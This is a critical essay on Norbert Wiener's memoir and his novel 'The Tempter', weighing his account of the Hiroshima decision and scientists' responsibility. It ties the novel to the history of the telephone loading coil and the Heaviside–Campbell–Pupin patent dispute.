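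Wiener's account of the proposed demonstration is poor. He says that officials "utterly ignored" the qualms of the scientists who knew most about the bomb, and flatly rejected a suggestion to invite Japanese authorities to a trial explosion in the South Pacific (p. 305). Franck and colleagues had proposed a demonstration in a desert or on a barren island, with representatives of all the United Nations watching. According to *The Manhattan Project*, the government's advisers did discuss a demonstration over lunch, after the physicist Ernest Lawrence suggested one, but turned it down. They reasoned that the bomb might be a dud, that the Japanese might shoot down the plane or put American prisoners in the area, and that the weapon would lose its shock value.

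In June a panel of four physicists, Oppenheimer, Compton, Lawrence and Enrico Fermi, considered the question again. According to OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office, they concluded that no technical test would convince Japan to surrender, and the Interim Committee, which advised on the bomb, agreed on 21 June. They also reported in their memorandum, which Teaching American History reproduces as *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*, that their colleagues' opinions were "not unanimous". These four knew as much about the bomb as anyone, and they can't be sorted into innocent scientists and ambitious administrators. Still, Wiener had some reason to complain. The Nuclear Museum reports that when Franck brought his report to Washington, an aide to Stimson falsely told him that the secretary was away.

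Wiener also wondered whether the United States would have used the bomb against a white enemy. He conceded that Germany was out of the war before the bomb was ready, but thought there might be "a certain degree of truth" in the charge that it would not have (p. 303). The Allied fire raids on Hamburg and Dresden count against that charge. His point about the consequences does not depend on the motive: many people in Asia would believe the charge, the Soviet Union would exploit it, and the United States would lose the moral standing that had drawn refugee scientists to the project.

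Historians still disagree about why the bomb was used, as the Truman Library Institute notes. Some accept that the aim was to avoid an invasion, while others stress the wish to impress the Soviet Union. In a 1963 interview, Groves said that the decision belonged to the president and dismissed the scientists' debates as academic. According to *The Most Awful Responsibility* (2025), from Harvard's Program on Science, Technology and Society, the historian Alex Wellerstein argues that Truman took no part in the decision to use the bomb. If Wellerstein is right, Wiener had good grounds for finding the policy-making poor, but he probably gave too much weight to personal ambition, since the programme was already heading towards using the bomb and did not need anyone to push for it to advance a career.

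### Wiener's right to judge

Wiener says he wished he could accept the policy makers' wisdom and give up his own judgment, but he had no reason to think theirs was better on the larger questions, whatever technical information they had. Some high officials of science had less than a tenth of his contact with scientists abroad, and he was used to thinking about the history of invention. He had also been proved right after years of lonely work in mathematics. He thought a scientist must back his guesses "even when he is a Cassandra and no one believes him" (p. 306).

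Wiener was right about Brownian motion when others doubted him, but that is weak evidence that he was right about Japan. When the historian Steve Heims asked scientists about Wiener's social concerns, they typically replied that he was a great mathematician but an eccentric, and that the responsibility of scientists lay outside his field. Technology and Society's *Norbert Wiener and the Counter-Tradition to the Dream of Mastery* reports this and takes Wiener's side. Wiener's claim is more modest than his critics made it, since he says only that the officials' judgment was not superior to his own. That is enough to justify refusing to help them and speaking in public, but not deciding for everyone else.

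Wiener writes that all these ideas passed through his mind "on the very day of Hiroshima" (p. 306). They can't all have, at least not in this form, because he discusses the Rosenbergs, whom the FBI arrested in 1950. The *Atlantic* letter, which Technology and Society's *Norbert Wiener and the Call for Ethical Engagement* quotes at length, shows that he held some of these views by the end of 1946. But his own account is the only evidence that he foresaw the "witch hunt" of the following years on that day (p. 307).

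Wiener made that forecast because he thought the public disliked the bomb, felt guilty about it and would look for someone to blame. Scientists had made it and seemed a strange, closed group, so the public would accuse them of wanting its power. Wiener thought that working scientists had little desire for power, but that a group of "administrative gadget workers" knew the bomb gave them a new advantage. The public saw scientists as magicians and might sacrifice them to the gods, as other peoples had sacrificed their own magicians. Scientists had accepted secrecy for the length of the war, but now they would be guarding secrets indefinitely, under suspicion and with the police examining their politics (pp. 306–308).

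Scientists did come under suspicion, and the government took away Oppenheimer's security clearance in 1954. But a Gallup poll in 1945 had found that 85 per cent of Americans approved of the bomb's use. Guilt was easier to find among scientists. Time reported that many of them had a bad conscience, and quoted Oppenheimer's remark that "the physicists have known sin". The investigators of those years were mainly looking for communists, and they pursued diplomats, teachers and actors as well, so fear of spies explains their interest in physicists better than public guilt does.

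### The scientist as an employee

The Epilogue describes laboratories where a scientist can hardly ask, as Wiener had, who wants the work and what for. Many American scientists now did secret work for the government, and their superiors deliberately divided up the problems so that "no man can be fully aware of the bearing of his own work" (p. 361). Wiener complains mainly that this produces bad science, but it also affects responsibility, because people who do not know what they are helping to make have no occasion to refuse.

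In a talk at Wabash College in Indiana, which Time reported, Wiener said the wartime rush to develop radar and the atomic bomb had brought in young men who were not yet able to work independently. Administrators had given them small pieces of problems and often discouraged their curiosity about the rest. Commercial firms had also grown more secretive, he said, and secrecy could even protect a scientist from the scrutiny that would have made him use his money well. He warned that people trained only for supervised routine work would have "nothing left to spare for their duties as citizens."

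However, knowing the purpose of the work does not make people refuse to do it. The senior physicists at Los Alamos knew what they were building, and Joseph Rotblat is the only one known to have left the project for reasons of conscience. Employment did not keep everyone quiet either, since Franck and colleagues wrote their protest inside a secret government laboratory. They knew what the work was for, which supports Wiener, but their knowledge did not change the outcome.

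Wiener also blamed the terms of employment. Scientists were better paid than ever, which attracted people who put pay first. Large laboratories made them punch a time clock and account for every minute of their research. Very short vacations and endless consultations, reports and visits left them, especially the young, no leisure to let ideas ripen (p. 361). He had been harsher about the danger of pay in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, writing that "a conscience which has been bought once will be bought twice", perhaps by a fascist or communist power with more to offer. This is unfair to the many scientists who took government money and stayed loyal, and Fuchs, the most damaging of the atomic spies, acted mainly from conviction.

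Wiener also faulted the employers for their short horizon. Business had perhaps learned to take long risks, but only ones it could calculate, and nobody can calculate the profit from a new idea. A discovery that needs fifty years to find a use will rarely repay whoever financed it, and industry was only beginning to apply some ideas that Leibniz had about 250 years earlier. Wiener compared science to a grove of sequoias, whose wood comes from many centuries of sun and rain. Hardly any fortune stays in the same hands for even one century, so an owner who values the grove in money cannot farm it and has to exploit it like a mine, leaving a wasteland (pp. 361–362).

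Wiener wanted to leave the grove to lasting institutions such as universities, academies and foundations. He argued that, just as insurance companies sell annuities as well as protection against disaster, a society should provide for rare good fortune, above all the sudden appearance of a great and original mind (pp. 362–363). But actuaries work from tables of past deaths, and Wiener himself called this benefit incalculable, so the comparison gives no basis for deciding how much to spend.

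Industry also did better than he allows. In the late 1940s, Claude Shannon founded information theory at Bell Telephone Laboratories, and others there invented the transistor. And the universities were closer to the military than Wiener's praise of them suggests. He thanks MIT's administrators for protecting him from unwarranted claims on his time (p. 365), but by then MIT was running Lincoln Laboratory, which was designing the air defence of North America with money from the armed forces.

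Wiener grants that a large laboratory has "a limited case" and may do many important things, but he objects to administrators who believe that a mass attack can solve anything. He says that monkeys at typewriters would eventually produce the works of Shakespeare, but almost certainly only after producing nearly all possible nonsense, which somebody would have to throw away. He feared that a new theory of Einstein's rank, issued as a government report, would go unread among the fifth-rate ones. He also thought that administrators who doubted their own intellectual ability had a motive to diminish their scientists (pp. 363–365). Unlike the monkeys, a laboratory's staff choose what to try, and the Manhattan Project built its bomb in about three years. Wiener never questioned the quality of its technical work. He seems to be right that such a programme suits a known goal much better than an unexpected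 idea.

A larger difficulty is that Wiener says universities depend on the faith that the development of knowledge "must ultimately conspire in the good of all men" (pp. 362–363), though sixty pages earlier he had described knowledge that might destroy millions of them. A university can protect a scientist who wants to refuse, but once it publishes a result, it has no more control than he does over who uses it.

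Wiener never says who should have decided about the bomb. He did not trust the administrators or the generals, and he thought the public was demanding secrecy. His account of Hiroshima mentions Congress only as a danger to officials' careers, although its demand for an accounting was one of the few democratic checks on the project. Franck and colleagues, by contrast, wanted the highest political leaders to weigh the first use of the bomb, with no attack on Japan unless the United Nations and the American public approved. They proposed to control the weapon afterwards by rationing uranium ore between nations.

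## The Tempter and the company that takes over an idea

Wiener never names the officials and gadgeteers he blames for the use of the atomic bomb. In *The Tempter*, published on 22 October 1959, he invented a narrator rather like them.

Kirkus Reviews (1959) summarised the plot of *The Tempter*. Gregory James, a Russian by birth who studied in Switzerland, is chief engineer of William Controls. He has pioneered control devices for ships and for automation, and he enjoys business manoeuvres as well as pure science. The company wants to borrow the ideas of an eccentric, self-taught English engineer of genius by barely legal means, and it needs a scientist with a good name as cover. James tempts Diego Dominguez, whose reputation far exceeds his ability, into providing it. James has had little life outside his work. His only love died young, and he regards his employer's children almost as his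 own. The novel is a letter in which he defends his life to his employer's eldest son.

The mathematician Philip J. Davis, who had attended Wiener's lectures, identified the real events behind the plot in *The Inner Turbulence of Genius* (2005). Wiener drew on the history of the loading coil, which engineers place at intervals along a telephone line to reduce the weakening and distortion of speech. The Englishman corresponds to Oliver Heaviside, Dominguez to the Columbia University professor Michael Pupin, and the company to the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T). Wiener moved the story from telephones to automatic control, his own field.

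### Heaviside's condition

Speech mixes high and low tones. On a long telephone cable the high tones fade faster than the low ones and travel at a different speed, so the words blur. Before 1900 the main remedy was thick copper wire. AT&T's line between New York and Chicago, opened in 1892, used about 900 pounds of copper per mile.

Heaviside had been a telegraph operator until 1874, when he gave up the job because of deafness and began to study electrical theory on his own. In 1887 he worked out when a line would carry a signal without distortion:

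R/L = G/C

All four quantities are per mile of line. R is the resistance of the wires, and L is their inductance, which opposes changes in the current. G is the conductance of the insulation, which measures how much current leaks through it, and C is the capacitance, the ability of the two wires to store charge between them. When R/L equals G/C, all tones weaken by the same proportion and travel at the same speed, so the listener hears a fainter copy of what the speaker said. In a real cable, R/L is much larger than G/C. Heaviside saw that the practical way to reduce R/L was to increase L.

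Shaw (1951), in *Inductive Loading for Telephone Facilities*, a history written on behalf of AT&T's engineers, gives the capacitance of an early cable as 0.070 microfarad per mile. If its wires were thin 19-gauge copper, each mile would typically have a resistance of 85 ohms, an inductance of 0.001 henry and a conductance of one microsiemens. R/L is then 85,000 per second, while G/C is only about 14.

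The engineers put a 0.250-henry coil into this cable every 1.25 miles, which added 0.2 henry per mile. The coils' resistance raised R to about 103 ohms, but R/L still fell to about 510. Although this was some 36 times too large to meet Heaviside's condition, Shaw reports that the loss fell from 1.05 to 0.28 decibels per mile. After twenty miles, more than a quarter of the power would be left instead of less than one per cent. Meeting the condition fully would have cost more than it was worth.

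### Campbell, Pupin and the patents

In 1893 Heaviside proposed inserting separate coils at equal distances along a line. He published the idea but never patented it, so Davis is wrong to say he did. He did not specify the coils' size or spacing, and the British Post Office did not take up the proposal.

The spacing of the coils limits how high a tone the line can carry. On the cable in the example, a tone of 1,000 cycles per second has a wavelength of about 8.75 miles, so there are seven coils to each wave. Higher tones have shorter waves, so there are fewer coils to each. Above about 2,300 cycles per second there are too few, and the line suppresses the sound.

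George Campbell, an engineer at the Bell company's laboratory in Boston, solved this problem in 1899. The engineer who had brought him there, John Stone Stone, had corresponded with Heaviside until the end of 1891. According to Pestrikov and Yermolov (2019), in *The struggle for the range of telephone communication*, Heaviside gave Stone the help he asked for with long-distance lines. Stone wanted to raise the inductance by using wire made of copper and iron. Campbell was supposed to investigate this but had a small budget, and he turned to coils. He knew about Heaviside's condition, though apparently not about the proposal of 1893. His equation for a loaded line was:

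cosh(γ′d) = cosh(γd) + (Z/2Z₀) sinh(γd)

Here d is the distance between coils, Z is the impedance of a coil (its opposition to alternating current) and Z₀ is the line's impedance without coils. γ describes how a wave weakens and shifts along each mile of the line without coils, and γ′ describes the same for the line with coils. The equation has no simple solution for the best spacing, so Campbell drew graphs that engineers could use to find it. On 6 September 1899 he and an assistant tested his coils on 46 miles of cable.

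Pupin applied for a patent that December and received it in June 1900. He later wrote that he had found the solution on a summer holiday in Switzerland in 1894. A patent he received that year relied on capacitors and included coils only so that engineers could test the line, though Pestrikov and Yermolov treat it as an early form of the invention.

AT&T was slow to file Campbell's application and cut his tables and graphs, which left the application open to the charge that it did not fully disclose the invention. Pupin won the priority dispute in April 1904 because, Shaw reports, his disclosure was a few days earlier.

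By then AT&T had already bought Pupin's rights. It feared that if the dispute went on, Heaviside's publication would make the coil unpatentable, and it preferred to control both claims. It probably paid $455,000 over seventeen years, rather than all in 1900 as Pestrikov and Yermolov write. Pupin had received $200,000 by January 1901, and yearly payments continued until 1917. By one estimate, the coil saved AT&T $100 million in the first quarter of the century. The usual story is that the company offered Heaviside a token sum, which he refused because he wanted full credit.

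He did not get it. Engineers called the device the Pupin coil, and *Multiplex Telegraphy and Telephony*, a document printed for the US Congress, listed it under that name among the five key inventions of telephony.

### Wiener's versions of the story

Wiener had wanted to tell this story for about twenty years. Davis (1995), in *Modesty Is Not a Virtue*, reports that Wiener tried to interest Orson Welles in it in 1941, the year Welles's film *Citizen Kane* came out.

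He returned to it in *Invention*, a short popular book that Jason Epstein, an editor at Doubleday, had asked him to write. Wiener finished the manuscript in June 1954, while also working on *I Am a Mathematician*, but then lost interest and gave back the advance. An archivist at MIT found the manuscript among his papers decades later, and MIT Press published it in 1993.

According to Davis's 1995 review, Wiener claims in *Invention* that Pupin and AT&T deprived Heaviside of fame and fortune. He also attacks "megabuck science", meaning large laboratories and a generation of researchers who care more about money than the truth. He contrasts this with the individual genius, whose inventions he calls "acts of Grace". Davis found the book fascinating but flawed because Wiener tried to do too much in it, and he noticed that Wiener's usually elegant prose turned strident when something upset him.

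This emphasis on genius is hard to reconcile with Wiener's view in the memoir that the ideas behind the automatic factory belonged to the times. The history of the loading coil partly supports both views. Heaviside was years ahead of the telephone engineers with his condition, but Campbell and Pupin designed a workable coil within months of each other. If neither had existed, somebody else would probably have invented it soon.

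### Wiener's own patents

Wiener himself had sold inventions to AT&T. Around 1930 he had an idea for an adjustable electrical network, and his student Yuk Wing Lee turned Wiener's wasteful first design into an economical one. Lee built a working model for a research company allied to the film industry. The rights later came back to the two inventors, and Lee found a buyer in Bell Telephone Laboratories, AT&T's research arm (pp. 133–134).

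Getting a patent was extremely dull work. Wiener says that an inventor goes from "a game of ideas to a game of words", since a patent's force depends on the legal phrasing of its claims and has little to do with the invention's merits. He adds that a patent gives little protection if its owner is a private person without money (p. 134). When he was teaching in China in 1935 and 1936, he and Lee went to Tientsin to collect part of their pay from an AT&T agent. They also had to get a patent application through the American embassy, where they ended up explaining the consular secretary's own instruction book to him (pp. 194–195).

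Bell never used the invention. Wiener calls the result a "paper patent" that the company only ever meant to hold as a threat to competitors. Shortly before it expired, radio and television firms became very curious about it (p. 135). Wiener can't have known for certain what Bell had intended, and a company may buy an invention in good faith and later find something better. But he had good reason to feel disappointed, and this probably made him more willing to side with Heaviside.

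AT&T used the loading coil across its telephone system under Pupin's name, but it paid Wiener and Lee for their network and then left it unused. A novel about Wiener and Lee's case would have had no Dominguez, since the company had a valid contract with the real inventors. Yet the public got nothing from their invention while the patent lasted, and Wiener had no say in whether it was used once he had sold it.

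Wiener also thought that patents were bad for inventors' characters, because the prospect of selling an idea tempts an inventor to try to stop progress at the point he has reached. A mathematician knows that others will soon go beyond his results, and Wiener wanted inventors to see their own work the same way, as a step toward later work (pp. 266–267). This view is compatible with his concern about who had been first with the loading coil, since an inventor can want credit for an idea without wanting to control it, as Heaviside seems to have done.

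### Who was responsible

Heaviside published a true result for anyone to use, as Wiener thought a scholar should. He had no claim to payment from people who used it. A patent might have earned him something, but he was poor and would have struggled to defend one against AT&T.

Heaviside's publication should also have kept the coil free for everyone, because an earlier publication can defeat a later patent. It did not, because the two sides best placed to cite Heaviside, Campbell's and Pupin's, would each have destroyed their own claim by doing so. Wiener's decision to publicise the automatic factory has a similar problem, because a company can still patent the details that make an idea work after the idea itself is no longer secret.

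In the novel, Dominguez lends his name to work that is not his. He could refuse, though the company might then find another front man. Wiener had not excused himself on those grounds when the missile builder could get his paper elsewhere. By the same standard, Dominguez is responsible for taking part, whether or not he could have protected the Englishman.

Pupin does not fit this role very well. He had a doctorate from Berlin, did his own mathematics on the spacing of the coils and came to AT&T as a rival with his own patent, so nobody at the company had to tempt him into claiming the invention. He profited from a dispute in which neither side wanted to bring up Heaviside, which is less than admirable, but he did not knowingly front for somebody else's ideas. If Wiener meant Dominguez as a portrait of Pupin, the portrait was unfair.

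James is the character most to blame in the novel because he understands the most. He is a good enough engineer to see what the Englishman's ideas are worth, and he knows how little Dominguez could have contributed. Many of the scientists in the Epilogue of *I Am a Mathematician* cannot see where their work is leading, but James has no such excuse. He acts for a company he does not own, so he may tell himself that he was only serving it. He has no clear counterpart in the history of the coil.

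Kirkus's summary also mentions no one like Campbell, an employee who did original work and got little of the credit. Leaving him out makes the company look worse than AT&T was. AT&T's engineers had to solve problems that Heaviside had not. They had to design coils of very low resistance, with cores made from miles of fine steel wire, and learn where coils did harm. On lines of bare wire strung between poles, they at first placed the coils too close together. Shaw records that in long wet spells, when more current leaked away, these lines sometimes worked worse than lines without coils.

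Even so, Wiener had a point about the company. Shaw says that Bell people did all the development of coil loading "without outside aid". He acknowledges Heaviside's mathematics, but describes the early suggestions about coils as speculation and does not mention the letters to Stone. AT&T was entitled to use what Heaviside had published, but its purchase of the rival claims is harder to defend. It bought them partly so that nobody would test them against Heaviside's publication, and this kept other companies from freely using an idea he had offered to everyone.

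### The tempter as narrator

In *Invention* Wiener blamed Pupin and AT&T. The novel's title shifts attention to the man who makes the offer, and the reader hears about the deal from him, the person who arranged it. This does not excuse Dominguez, who still has to accept the offer.

This choice let Wiener give James whatever motives he liked, including real pleasure in the science. In the memoir, he had little evidence about the motives of the men in charge of the bomb and had to guess. He also gave James some details from his own life. James works on automation and comes from Russia, as Wiener's father did. Wiener may have wanted to show that a man much like himself could end up on the other side. But an invented confession is not evidence of how real companies behave, so the novel can't prove the suspicions Wiener expressed in the memoir.

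James addresses the letter to the employer's son, whose family owns the company that took over the idea. He loves the son and so has a reason to make himself look good, and readers have to allow for this. Kirkus called the book an apologia, a defence of a life, which leaves open how far James admits that he did wrong.

James also fits awkwardly with one of Wiener's historical claims. In the memoir, Wiener says that scientists had not normally expected to meet "men who lied or men who intrigued" among their colleagues, and that since the war, adventurers who would once have become stock promoters had been invading science (p. 272). But the novel covers some forty years of applied science, and the dispute behind it took place around 1900. If Wiener was right about Pupin and AT&T, intrigue existed in science long before the war.

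Kirkus Reviews praised the novel as an interesting, authentic and easily understandable picture of applied science, and was all the more disappointed by Wiener's "pedestrian use of language". It rated the book above average because of its subject and its author's fame. SF Encyclopedia's *Wiener, Norbert* describes the novel as being about the gap between scientific research and the industrial exploitation of an invention, and notes that it is not science fiction. Wiener still hoped for a film, but Davis says that Hollywood saw little money in a drama about competing claims to a scientific idea, and wonders whether a femme fatale would have helped.
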